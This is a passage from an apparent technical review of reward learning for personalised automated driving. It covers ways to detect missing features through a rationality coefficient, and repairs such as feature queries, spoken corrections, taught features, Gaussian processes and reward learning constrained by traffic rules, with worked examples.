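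Researchers could use simulated drivers to measure how much variation the method itself produces. They could create 15 simulated drivers who share the same true reward and make random mistakes according to the choice model, then put them through the whole procedure, including the choice of the best five runs. If their trajectories were as varied as the real drivers', the variety in the study would not be evidence of different styles. A second group of simulated drivers with known differences would show whether the procedure can recover those differences from 100 answers.

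The nearly identical trajectories from the hand-coded features need a similar check. They came from a scenario with one other car, where the features may seldom conflict, although it did separate User 13 from the other drivers. Researchers could compare the same rewards in scenes that force a choice, such as a slow car ahead with a fast one approaching in the next lane. If the drivers' trajectories differed there, the weights would contain differences that the original scenario did not reveal. If the trajectories stayed the same even though the drivers gave different answers about such scenes, the case against the four features would be much stronger.

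The most direct test is to ask the drivers, as a study in Bıyık's thesis did by having people rate trajectories that a planner had optimised for their learned rewards. To test for individual style, each driver should compare a trajectory from their own model with one from another driver's model, without knowing which is which. With only one comparison for each of 15 drivers, at least 12 would have to choose their own for the result to be unlikely by chance (p = .018), so several comparisons per driver would be better. Including the trajectory from the hand-coded features would show whether the learned feature makes the ride better or only different.

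## Detecting that a feature is missing

Researchers can compare drivers only if they have a group of people who answered the same queries, but a car that serves one passenger has only that passenger's input. The ordinary learning loop does not show whether the features can explain this input, because it divides probability among the available sets of weights, and one set is always the most probable even when all of them fit badly.

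### Estimating how rational the input looks

The rationality coefficient, usually written β, can measure how well the reward model fits a person's behavior. It multiplies the reward in the choice model, so β = 0 describes someone who chooses at random, and a large β describes someone who almost always picks the option with the highest reward. Many systems fix β in advance, but *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) estimates it from people's movements and treats it as the robot's confidence in its own predictions. The robot was safer and more efficient with an estimated β than with a fixed one when people had goals or avoided obstacles that were missing from its model.

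Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied this idea to learning what a person wants from physical corrections. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended it to demonstrations, where the method is easier to follow. For every candidate set of weights w and every candidate β, the system computes the probability of the demonstrated trajectory ξ. Written with rewards instead of the costs that the researchers use, this is

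P(ξ | w, β) = exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w·Φ(ξ′))

The sum runs over the trajectories ξ′ that the person could have produced. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each combination of w and β. The researchers allow only weight vectors of length 1, so that β alone represents how consistently the person chooses.

Suppose a driver can choose among four drives, which the model scores on progress and clearance. The table gives the probability of each choice at β = 5, using invented scores.

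| Drive | Progress | Clearance | All weight on progress | Equal weights | All weight on clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge in front | 1 | 0 | 80% | 16% | 0.5% |
| Merge behind | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 16% | 80% |
| Wait for a bigger gap | 0.7 | 0.7 | 18% | 66% | 18% |
| Stay behind a lorry | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

A high weight on progress explains merging in front well, but none of the weights explain staying behind the lorry. A random choice would produce that drive 25% of the time, far more often than the weights in any column of the table predict. The drive scores below average on both features, so the best estimate of β is zero for any non-negative weights. The driver may have wanted to stay in the right-hand lane, which neither feature measures.

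The system flags a possible missing feature when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights. It also learns less from these demonstrations. At β = 0, every set of weights gives the demonstration the same probability, so the system's belief about the weights does not change.

### Tests with demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features measured efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The system considered 19 sets of weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 alternative trajectories.

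When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β for the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 combined, the weights were still correct, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one good demonstration. They also asked people to keep the arm away from their own bodies, a distance that the robot did not measure. All the weights were then about equally probable, and β was near the bottom of its range, as the method is designed to do when a feature is missing.

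A low β can also come from a feature that is on the list but whose formula does not match how people understand the task. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole trajectory, so the best-scoring trajectory went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. The single demonstration the researchers examined left the weights unclear, although all 12 together identified them with a reasonably high β.

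### When a known feature hides the gap

The main failure occurred when people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position. Some of their trajectories also stayed far from the laptop. For one of these, the system inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. A known feature explained the demonstration, so nothing indicated that another feature was missing. Other people took a short path that ignored the laptop, and the one demonstration examined from that group gave a low β.

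The same thing can happen with comparison queries. In the earlier left-lane example, speed is the only feature, so β is the size of the fitted weight. When faster drives tend to use the left lane, β is higher for the passenger who likes that lane (1.25) than for the one who has no lane preference (1). The passenger with the missing feature therefore looks more rational than the one whose preferences the model fully describes, and a check for low β would not detect the missing feature.

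Varied input reduces this risk. If some queries pair high speed with the right lane and others pair it with the left, the model can no longer use speed as a proxy for lane choice. Bobu and colleagues expect the problem to grow with more flexible models, which can represent so many rewards that one may fit almost any small set of inputs. An engineer who adds features may therefore need more data to detect any that are still missing.

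### Learning less from a correction

Corrections arrive while the robot is moving, when there is no time to update the probability of every combination of weights and β. For these, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from wasted effort. A person who wants the arm closer to the table can push it straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the arm happens to end up lower, a smaller push would have lowered it just as much, so they were probably trying to change something else. The estimate is

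β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the measured features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push (seven for an arm with seven joints). With k = 7 and ‖u‖² = 10, β̂ is 3.5 if ‖u*‖² is 9 and 0.44 if ‖u*‖² is 2.

The system uses β̂ and the change in the features to estimate p, the probability that the correction concerned a feature on the list. To calibrate this step, the researchers used pushes for which they already knew the answer. The update, again written with rewards, is

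new w = old w + α × p × (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

where α sets how fast the system learns. At p = 1, this is the usual update from a correction. At p = 0, the weights don't change.

In recorded pushes from 12 people, Bobu and colleagues found a significantly higher β̂ when the feature people were correcting was on the robot's list (p = .0017). The estimates were close to zero for unlisted features but varied widely for listed ones, so a single low value is weak evidence that a feature is missing. Pushes aimed at an unlisted feature also noticeably changed the listed features, so a system that treated every push as reliable would have learned from these side effects.

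The researchers had 12 participants correct the robot while it was learning. When the feature was not on the list, the robot's behaviour ended up closer to the target with the β-based update than with the usual one (p = .001). When the feature was on the list, the two updates performed about equally well (p = .9991). With the β-based update, participants noticed less unintended learning but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task. That fits the method, which limits the damage from a missing feature but does not learn what the person wanted.

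Everyone in this experiment taught the robot the same target behaviour, which the researchers had shown them. The results therefore show that β can reveal a gap that the experimenters created, but not that it can reveal one that arises from somebody's personal taste.

A low β can also result from a wrong model of how people choose, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this from an incomplete feature list. In a driving example from *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), people approaching a traffic light that rarely turned red tended to stop, although accelerating had the higher expected reward. A model that treated people as roughly rational did not predict this, but one that allowed for their attitude to risk did. An engineer using the first model might have searched for a missing feature when the fault was in how the model represented decisions.

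### Features that are on the list but poorly taught

People can also fail to teach a feature that the system does measure. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own rationality coefficient, so that feature i contributes βᵢwᵢΦᵢ to the choice. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢwᵢ. If this product is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature (wᵢ ≈ 0) or may not have paid attention to it while demonstrating (βᵢ ≈ 0). The researchers call a feature underspecified when the demonstrations provide too little evidence about it.

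Their method looks for underspecified features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it within a narrow range. To learn what counts as narrow, the researchers simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to each feature and recorded the variances. The system compares a person's variances with both sets of simulated variances and selects the most probable combination of underspecified features. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, since these would also vary widely.

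How much a driver's average headway varies between drives can be evidence of whether they attend to headway. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 seconds for drivers who do and 0.4 seconds for those who don't. If one person's average headways from ten drives have a standard deviation of 0.35 seconds, and the averages are normally distributed, that result is about 60 times as likely for a driver who doesn't attend to headway as for one who does.

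In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use this diagnosis to choose comparison queries. They start with the distribution over weights that the demonstrations support, then reset it so that all weights are equally plausible for underspecified features and concentrated near zero for irrelevant ones. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the underspecified features, so queries chosen to maximise information gain mainly concern those features. The robot can also name the feature it is uncertain about and ask the person to focus on it.

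The researchers tested the method in two simulated kitchen and tabletop scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors. Across 20 combinations of scene and underspecified features, the new starting distribution beat standard active querying by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four queries in one scene with two underspecified features. When the system wrongly classified a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discarded useful information and so started at a disadvantage.

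In a study with 12 people, the new starting distribution and the explanations each improved the learned reward after ten queries (p < .001 for each), and using them together improved it most. The explanations also made the queries easier to answer. But the researchers gave the system the correct list of underspecified features and simulated the demonstrations that had left them out. The study therefore tested whether targeted queries help once the diagnosis is right, but not whether the system can make that diagnosis from real people's demonstrations. The earlier study by Merker and colleagues has the same limitation, because the robot's explanations to the 12 participants always named the right feature.

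Asking people to focus on one feature also had a drawback in tests with simulated answers. When only one feature was underspecified, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse. People who consider only the distance to a laptop don't show how to trade it off against the other features.

Unlike an underspecified feature, a missing feature is not on the list and has no formula to give it a value for each trajectory, so the system cannot calculate its variance or ask about it by name. A missing feature could also lead the system to ask the wrong question. If a driver moves aside for oncoming trucks and the model has no feature for trucks, the driver's distance from the lane centre will vary a great deal. The system might then attribute this variation to the driver not paying attention to lane keeping, and ask about that instead of trucks.

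### What would have to hold for driving

Bobu, Merker and their colleagues ran all these experiments on real or simulated robot arms or in a small simulated grid. Bobu and colleagues hoped to study cars next, among other systems. Their methods should work for driving only if several conditions hold.

The model must account for other traffic. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) estimated β for another driver, using five hand-written features, and made the automated car more cautious when β was low. In a simulated roundabout with a distracted driver, the car collided in 25% of runs without this estimate and in none with it. So β can be useful in traffic, at least for judging predictions about other drivers. But when the researchers used a model in which the other driver ignored the automated car, β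 stayed low even for simulated drivers who responded to it rationally. Likewise, when β is estimated for a person's own driving, a poor model of the surrounding cars could look like a missing feature.

The alternatives must also be realistic, because a driver can look irrational for not choosing a drive that was never possible. The variance method similarly needs drives in comparable traffic, because headway varies with congestion even for a driver who watches it closely.

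The effort formula would need a different kind of correction. A person can push a robot arm in many directions, but a pedal mainly changes speed. Almost every press is the most efficient way to produce the speed change that follows, so u and u* are nearly equal and β̂ is very high. If a passenger braked because a truck was too close, the braking would look like clear evidence of a preference about speed.

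Finally, engineers need to know what values β takes when no feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues could calibrate their method because they had told people what to teach. For driving, researchers could, for example, ask people to choose the drive with the larger gap, then compare β with the gap on the feature list and with it left off. The system also needs enough input before it acts on β. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) simulated a car that inferred an oncoming driver's intention after about a third of a second. The cars passed 0.19 m apart on average when the starting belief was correct, but collided when it was wrong.

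### Telling a missing feature from noise or changing weights

Because engineers control what each comparison query contains, they can use queries to help tell a missing feature apart from inconsistent answers and changing weights. The following procedure is based on reasoning from the choice model, and none of the studies above tried it.

The engineer first repeats about 20 queries in the same session, with others in between and the two drives on opposite sides of the screen. If the passenger gives the same answer a share A of the time, then the highest accuracy that any model could reach on these queries is

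(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If passengers give the same answer 82% of the time when a question is repeated, the limit on a model's accuracy is 90%. A model with 88% accuracy would then be wrong mostly because of noise in the answers, whereas an accuracy of 70% would suggest that the model is getting something stable wrong. Twenty repeats measure agreement only to within about 17 percentage points, so a small gap between accuracy and the limit is weak evidence of such an error. Passengers who remember their earlier answers will also seem more consistent than they are.

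Next, the engineer repeats the same queries in a different situation, such as after a frustrating drive in heavy traffic. If the passenger chooses A with probability p each time, choosing A then B and choosing B then A both have probability p(1 − p), so noise makes switches equally likely in both directions. Suppose nine of ten switches are to the faster drive. Noise would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 2% of the time, so the passenger's weights have probably changed. A missing feature of the drives could not cause this, because the drives are the same both times.

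Preferences can also depend on the traffic shown in a query, so the engineer groups the model's errors by situation, such as an open road, a slow car ahead or a car merging. If fitting separate weights for each group removes most of the errors on held-out answers, the driver's weights may change with the situation. But a missing feature can produce the same pattern. For example, if faster drives tend to use the left lane in some situations and avoid it in others, an unmeasured lane preference will make the fitted weight on speed differ between the groups.

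Pairs of drives that tie on every known feature can distinguish a missing feature from noise, because the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice whatever the weights are. The engineer could prepare 12 such pairs, each with one drive in the left lane and one in the right. If the passenger picks the same lane at least ten times, noise is an unlikely explanation (p = .039), and the feature set is missing something about lanes. Active querying by information gain would never choose these pairs, because the answers cannot change the weights, so the engineer has to add them deliberately.

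| Explanation | Repeated queries | Errors grouped by situation | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy answers | Answers switch equally often in both directions | No clear pattern | About 50% for each drive |
| Changing weights | Answers switch mostly one way when the situation changes | Separate weights remove most errors | About 50% for each drive |
| Missing feature | Answers are more consistent than the model predicts | Separate weights may help, but errors usually remain | One kind of drive wins consistently |

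A preference between tied drives can also come from a wrong formula for an existing feature. A steady speed of 0.8 and a speed that alternates equally between 1.0 and 0.72 have the same average on the simulator's speed feature, but a passenger could easily prefer one of them. To rule this out, the engineer can match the speeds as well as the feature values. Exact ties may be hard to find, but near ties are good enough if the fitted model predicts no more than, say, a 55% chance that the passenger will prefer either drive.

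The tied pairs test only the differences that the engineer puts into them. Twelve pairs that vary the lane will not show that a passenger dislikes uneven braking, and no animation will show a dislike of vibration. To look for features nobody has thought of, engineers could search for tied drives whose paths and speeds differ as much as possible, then ask the passenger to explain any strong preference.

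The two rounds of repeats and the 12 tied pairs add 52 answers, about half as many as each driver gave for training in the study by Katz and colleagues. Before asking passengers for these extra answers, researchers could test the procedure on simulated passengers with a known missing feature, known noise or known changes in their weights, and count how often it identifies the right cause.

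## Repairing the model: new features, flexible functions and weights that change with traffic

An engineer who knows why a model misjudges a passenger can choose a suitable repair. Some repairs only estimate the weights on the existing features more accurately. Others add a feature, replace a fixed formula with a flexible one, or let the weights change with the traffic. Most repairs need more information from people, such as a reason for each choice or a demonstration. A flexible reward fitted to a few dozen answers can also favour driving that nobody would want.

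### Asking which feature decided the choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a second question, which asked what feature was most responsible for the person's preference. They assumed that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

P(feature i) = exp(β wᵢ|ΔΦᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(β wⱼ|ΔΦⱼ|)

Here ΔΦᵢ is the difference between the two drives on feature i, and β expresses how reliably people identify their own reasons.

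In the original lane change example, merging in front and merging behind differ by 0.5 on both progress and clearance. For a passenger with weights of 3 on progress and 1 on clearance, the contributions are 1.5 and 0.5, so at β = 1 this passenger would name progress as the reason 73% of the time. If someone chooses to merge in front and also names progress, the probability that they favour progress rises from 50% to 88%, as it would after two comparisons. A reason can also help when one drive is better on both features, because nearly everyone will pick that drive but people with different weights will tend to give different reasons.

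The researchers tested the method with seven driving features: distance from the lane centre, distance from the road edge, heading, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right lane, and not reversing. Ten people answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a reason. The same people then compared the best drives under the two learned rewards in ten new traffic scenes, and picked the drive from the reward learned with reasons 74% of the time. But the comparisons with a reason gave the system up to twice as many answers, so the result does not show that a reason is more useful than another comparison.

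People in a pilot study also chose more consistently when they had to explain their choices. The estimated rationality coefficient was 5.65 with reasons and 1.6 without. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, that means picking the higher-reward drive 94% of the time with reasons and 69% without. Part of the improvement may come from the queries, because the method favours pairs that differ on only a few features, which are easier to judge.

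Feature queries can improve the learned weights, but they cannot reveal a feature that is missing from the list. The formula divides all the probability among the listed features, so a passenger who disliked the vibration must choose a different feature or skip the question. Basu and colleagues let people skip, which improved the learned weights in simulations, but the system makes no use of a skipped question. A "none of these" option would be more informative, because a passenger who kept choosing it would show the engineer that the list is incomplete.

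### Explaining a correction aloud

A correction is ambiguous in much the same way as a choice. A driver who steers away from traffic cones also moves away from the lane centre, so a system that learns from the steering alone will infer that the driver cares less about lane keeping. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets drivers explain their corrections as they make them. The system uses up to six fixed features: distance to cones, distance to puddles, distance to other cars, lane position, the risk of leaving the road, and speed.

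A language model receives the driver's words along with the feature changes that the correction caused. For each feature, it estimates whether the remark is relevant, how much the weight should change, and how confident it is in that change. The system then combines the two sources:

new weight = old weight + V / (V + S) × (S × ΔΦ + μ)

ΔΦ is the change in the feature caused by the correction, and μ is the weight change the language model suggests. V is large for features the remark concerns and small for the others. S is small when the language model is confident and large when it is not.

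Suppose a driver's steering raises the cone feature by 0.5 and lowers the lane feature by 0.5. With V = 1 for both, learning from the steering alone would raise the cone weight by 0.5 and lower the lane weight by 0.5. If the driver also says to stay away from the cones, the language model might output an increase of 1 for the cone weight with high confidence (S = 0.1). With V = 1, that weight rises by 0.95. The lane weight, with V = 0.01, S = 9 and no suggested change, falls by just 0.005. If the driver only says "careful", S might be 9 for the cones too, and their weight would rise by 0.55, close to the 0.5 from steering alone.

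Abi Nader and colleagues report that the method reduced the error in the learned weights by over 70%, though the reduction varied by task. On a simulated two-lane road with a cone and a puddle, the error fell 87%, from 0.594 with steering alone to 0.076. In a simulated robot arm task, it fell 56%, from 0.102 to 0.044.

In a study with a steering wheel, 15 people tried to teach the car a driving style the researchers had shown them. Combining speech and steering gave a lower error than steering alone (p = .040) or speech alone (p = .015), and people ranked the combination above both. They found it easier to understand than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use.

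In simulation, where the drivers' remarks matched the features, speech alone had worked about as well as speech and steering combined. Real people were less direct, and some asked the car to move to the right lane, which doesn't correspond to any of the six features. The system treats such a remark as unclear and relies more on the steering. But the remark may point to a missing feature, so engineers should collect remarks that the system cannot match to a feature.

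Processing each spoken correction took roughly three to six seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 80 to 170 metres. The researchers expect faster models to cut the delay to less than a second. Until then, the method is better suited to learning for the next similar situation than to reacting to the current one.

*Drive My Way* (2026) uses instructions without physical corrections. Its system sets the parameters of a reward for safety, efficiency and comfort based on the instruction and the driving context, and experts then review the values. A request about anything else can change this reward only through those three terms.

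### Teaching a new feature by demonstration

If the engineer knows what is missing and the car can measure it, the simplest repair is to write another formula, as Sun and colleagues did for courtesy. Writing one is harder when only the passenger knows exactly what the missing feature is. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had people teach a missing feature to a robot arm. When a correction produces a low β, the robot prompts the person for "feature traces", movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, to teach the arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, a person starts with the cup above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

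People don't normally have to give the feature a numerical value. Every state in a trace should have a higher value than the states after it, so one short movement provides many comparisons. Traces in the experiments with the real arm averaged 39 states, which gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs per trace, or 7,410 for ten traces. The system adds another 90 pairs by treating all the starting states as equal to each other, and all the end states likewise.

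A small neural network then learns a feature that fits these pairs. The system adds this feature to the weighted sum with an initial weight of zero, then learns the weight from the correction it could not explain earlier.

The researchers compared feature teaching with a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations. They used three tasks, each with one missing feature, and gave both methods the features already on the list. Feature teaching came closer to the true reward with every amount of data they tried, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations.

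Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in an online simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much more accurate than random ones and did not differ significantly from features experts had taught (p = .0964), although a study this small could easily miss a difference. But the researchers had told everyone which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge they still need to test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, which is the usual situation when a passenger corrects a car.

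*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extended the same researchers' method to teaching every feature from scratch. This usually worked better than learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features. An engineer with a mostly adequate list of features should therefore keep it and ask the passenger to teach only the missing ones.

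Bobu and colleagues suggest that passengers could teach a car how fast to take curves. A passenger might start a trace at an uncomfortable speed in a bend and slow down until the ride feels right. Several things would make this harder than moving an arm:

- The trace begins with the driving that the passenger dislikes, so teaching a feature such as "too close to a lorry" would require a simulator.
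- The network needs the relevant measurements. The simulator that Katz and colleagues used has a straight road, so none of its eight numbers describes a bend.
- Slowing down in a bend can also increase the gap to the car ahead, and the network might learn the gap instead.

The robot arm had a similar problem with misleading correlations. The network performed poorly when it received both positions and orientations, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. To make that choice, an engineer must already know roughly what kind of feature is missing. And a passenger who wants "comfort" may not know what movement would demonstrate it.

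### Describing a new feature in words

Typing a sentence takes less effort than giving ten demonstrations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which a language model edits the feature list after each typed correction. If no existing feature covers the correction, the language model writes code to compute a new one. It can also broaden a feature, for instance from laptops to all electronic devices, and remove features that seem irrelevant. The system then learns the weights from demonstrations.

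The researchers tested FLEX in seven simulated navigation scenarios, scoring its behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A system that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00, and one that could only remove features from a long list scored between 0.43 and 1.00. In a separate test, 12 people corrected a simulated robot arm and rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than the add-only system (p = .006) and the remove-only system (p = .031).

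Again, the researchers had told the participants what to want, and most people would share these preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The language model relies on common sense to interpret a remark, and the researchers acknowledge that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. This is a serious limitation for driving styles, because the preferences that the standard features miss may be the unusual ones. A passenger who says "not so close to that lorry" could mean lorries, tall vehicles or anything in the next lane.

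The experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models would probably write better code. But they would still need more evidence from the passenger to choose between these meanings. The engineer could get that evidence by showing the passenger pairs of drives that score the same on the existing features but differ on one candidate feature.

### Replacing the weighted sum with a flexible function

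If the model measures the right quantities but uses the wrong formulas, the engineer can keep the measurements and stop assuming that the reward is a weighted sum. Bıyık and colleagues did this with a Gaussian process, which assumes that drives with similar feature values have similar rewards. Apart from a term that fixes the reward at one reference point, the similarity of two drives is

similarity = exp(−θd²)

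where d is the distance between their feature values and θ controls how quickly similarity fades. If speed is the only feature and θ is 10, drives at speeds of 0.8 and 0.9 have a similarity of 0.90. Drives at 0.8 and 0.3 have a similarity of 0.08, so an answer about one says little about the other.

This model can represent the passenger who likes to travel at 80% of the maximum speed. Each time they choose 0.8 over 1.0 or 0.6, the estimated reward rises near 0.8 and falls near the rejected speed. The reward can peak at 0.8 because the model has no formula that fixes the peak at the maximum speed.

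The researchers tested the method with ten people and a robot that played a version of mini-golf. Each person scored eight targets and then taught the robot their preferences, with the speed and angle of the shot as the only features. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at the extremes, so it can't favour a target in the middle. After 15 queries, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of each person's test answers on average, compared with 62% for the weighted sum. Each person answered only five test queries, so the difference is about six answers out of 50. The ratings are stronger evidence, as people gave the Gaussian process's best shot 6.9 out of 9 and the weighted sum's best shot 3.4.

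For driving, the researchers used only simulated answers, with four features. The Gaussian process did better than the weighted-sum model when the true reward was curved. It learned more slowly when the true reward was a weighted sum, but eventually matched the simpler model. An engineer who chooses the Gaussian process because the formulas might be wrong will therefore need some additional queries if the true reward is a weighted sum after all.

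A Gaussian process makes the reward a more flexible function of its input features, but it can't recover information those features leave out. One of the four driving features was the distance to the nearest lane centre, which is zero at the centre of every lane, so no function of it can express a preference for the right-hand lane. The engineer should therefore supply the car's position across the road and let the model learn which positions the passenger likes.

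Bıyık and colleagues note that someone still has to design the features, and that having many of them makes the computation heavy. More features also create more combinations for the queries to cover, so the 15 queries that were enough for two features in mini-golf may be far too few for a realistic driving model.

### Letting the weights change

A passenger's preferences can also depend on what has just happened. Basu and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with two-stage queries. The person first watches a short clip of traffic, in which another car might cut in. They choose between two ways for the drive to continue, and then between two continuations of the option they picked. The model has two sets of feature weights, which might represent a patient and an impatient mood, and it learns how the features of the previous clip affect the probability of each mood.

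Suppose a passenger has a 75% chance of being impatient after a clip in which another car cuts in, and a 25% chance after a calm clip. When patient, they let the next car merge 90% of the time, and when impatient, 10% of the time. The model predicts that they will let the car merge 30% of the time after the cut-in clip (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%) and 70% of the time after the calm one. A model with one set of weights would have to make the same prediction in both cases.

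In simulations, the method recovered both sets of weights, though the runs with users who made mistakes lasted up to 2,000 queries. But when ten real people tested it, the average reward under each person's two sets of weights differed by only 6% to 12%, and people's ratings of different drives did not depend significantly on the clip they had just watched.

Basu and colleagues suggest that the queries mostly taught the model what legal driving looks like, and that a simple animation may not make anyone angry or frustrated. People's preferences may still change on real roads, but the study provides no evidence that two-stage queries can capture those changes.

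The weights can also depend on the road. *Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) uses a planner with 15 hand-coded features, including acceleration, jerk and distance from the centre line. As the car moves, the planner works in repeated rounds, generating many possible drives in each. A neural network uses the features, steering and acceleration of these drives to set the 15 weights for the next round. The system averages the weights over recent rounds so that the driving style does not change abruptly.

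The researchers trained the network on human driving in the centre of Hamburg. During training, the expected distance between the planner's drives and the human's fell by 78% with the network, 74% with a mixture of several sets of weights, and 60% with a single set. These percentages probably overstate the network's advantage over a single set, because the network's distance was high to begin with.

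On test drives, the network did about as well as weights fitted separately to each type of situation, although it was not given the type. It was 13% closer to the human's driving in one situation, about equal in two, and worse at simple lane following, where it varied the weights more than necessary. Rosbach and colleagues turned off the prediction of other road users' movements for these tests and did not compare different drivers. Their results therefore show that the best weights vary with the road, but not that the network can capture an individual's preferences.

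An engineer who knows why a weight changes may not need a network. Suppose a driver cares less about the lane centre in sharper bends, so that the weight on lane keeping is a − b × curvature. Then

(a − b × curvature) × lane keeping = a × lane keeping − b × (curvature × lane keeping)

The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted sum with one new feature, lane keeping multiplied by curvature. The weights a and b are fixed, and the system can learn them from comparisons as usual. A network is more useful when many weights change in ways nobody can write down. But it can also hide a missing feature by adjusting the weights of the listed features whenever the missing feature would have mattered.

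### Keeping the learned reward within the traffic rules

A model that learns only from comparisons between safe drives has no direct evidence about dangerous ones. In the Gaussian process described above, for example, the estimated reward returns towards zero for drives unlike any in the queries. If a passenger dislikes all the ordinary options in a scene, those options may have negative estimated rewards, and a crash that never appeared in a query could score higher than all of them.

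Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, showed how easily this kind of error can occur. They trained two standard preference models on one person's choices between legal ways of approaching a stop sign. When tested on 100 pairs of one legal and one illegal drive, the models ranked the legal drive higher in only 40% and 31% of them. Adding 50 pairs with a violation to the training data raised these figures to 87% and 100%. However, an engineer cannot include every possible violation, and simulated violations may not be realistic.

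The researchers instead wrote the traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities such as position and speed change over time. One rule requires a car to stay behind a crossing and below a speed limit while a pedestrian is crossing. The logic gives each drive a score that is positive if the drive obeys the rules and negative if it breaks them. When a drive must meet several requirements, the score is the smallest margin by which it meets them. The person's choices determine weights that multiply these margins.

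Suppose drive A has a margin of 3 for its distance from the crossing and 1 for its speed, while drive B has margins of 1 and 3. Each drive's score is its smallest weighted margin. With weights of 1 on distance and 0.3 on speed, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.9, so the model ranks B, the slower drive, higher. Swapping the weights reverses the ranking. If a third drive enters the crossing, its distance margin is negative, and no choice of positive weights can raise its score above zero.

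Eight people compared 50 pairs of legal drives in each of two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, Karagulle and colleagues used 35 pairs for fitting and 15 for testing. The method correctly predicted 77.0% of the test answers for the stop sign, compared with 75.7% and 76.7% for the standard models. For the pedestrian crossing, it predicted 91.4%, compared with 88.4% and 88.7%. The guarantee therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy. The researchers also found that even 50 pairs could overwhelm people.

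The guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written down, and a legal drive can still frighten the passenger. The formulas in the experiment also described only position, speed and the presence of a pedestrian, so a preference about anything else would still depend on a missing feature. The method ranks drives correctly by legality, but the researchers had not yet used it to control a car.

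An engineer could also discard illegal drives before the learned reward ranks the rest. This would limit the damage from errors in any of the repairs, including a badly taught feature or faulty code from a language model.

### Matching the repair to the problem

The table lists a repair for each problem. An engineer who tries several repairs should test the chosen one on fresh answers, just as they would after choosing the best of many training runs.

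| Problem | Repair | What people provide | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features are adequate, but their weights are uncertain | Feature queries | A reason for each choice | People can name only listed features |
| A correction changes several features at once | QuickLAP | A spoken explanation with each correction | Remarks about unlisted features do not add them |
| A feature is missing, and the engineer can define it | A new hand-coded feature | New choices or demonstrations, if the old ones do not determine its weight | The car must be able to measure it |
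| A feature is missing, and the passenger can demonstrate it | Feature teaching | About ten traces per feature | Traces may start with unsafe driving |
| A feature is missing, and the passenger can describe it | Features written by a language model | A short correction, plus demonstrations for the weights | Common sense may misread personal preferences |
| The quantity is right, but its formula is wrong | A Gaussian process | Comparisons, with more needed as features are added | It cannot recover information that its inputs leave out |
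| Weights change with the passenger's mood | Reward dynamics | Many two-stage comparisons | The two moods barely differed in real people |
| Weights change with the road | A network that sets the weights, or a feature multiplied by the situation | Recorded driving for the network, comparisons for the new feature | A network can hide a missing feature |
| The learned reward favours illegal driving | Preference learning within formal traffic rules | About 50 comparisons per scenario | It enforces only the rules that engineers have written |

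## Learning a driver's style without a fixed feature list

The repairs described so far keep a separate reward that scores each drive. Several systems published in 2026 instead personalise the driving policy itself, the neural network that turns what the car senses into a path or into steering and pedal commands. They learn from recordings of people driving, so nobody has to list what matters to each person. But engineers still write features for these systems, usually as training targets or as scores of how closely the car matches a driver. A feature missing from those targets or scores can be as hard to notice as one missing from a reward.

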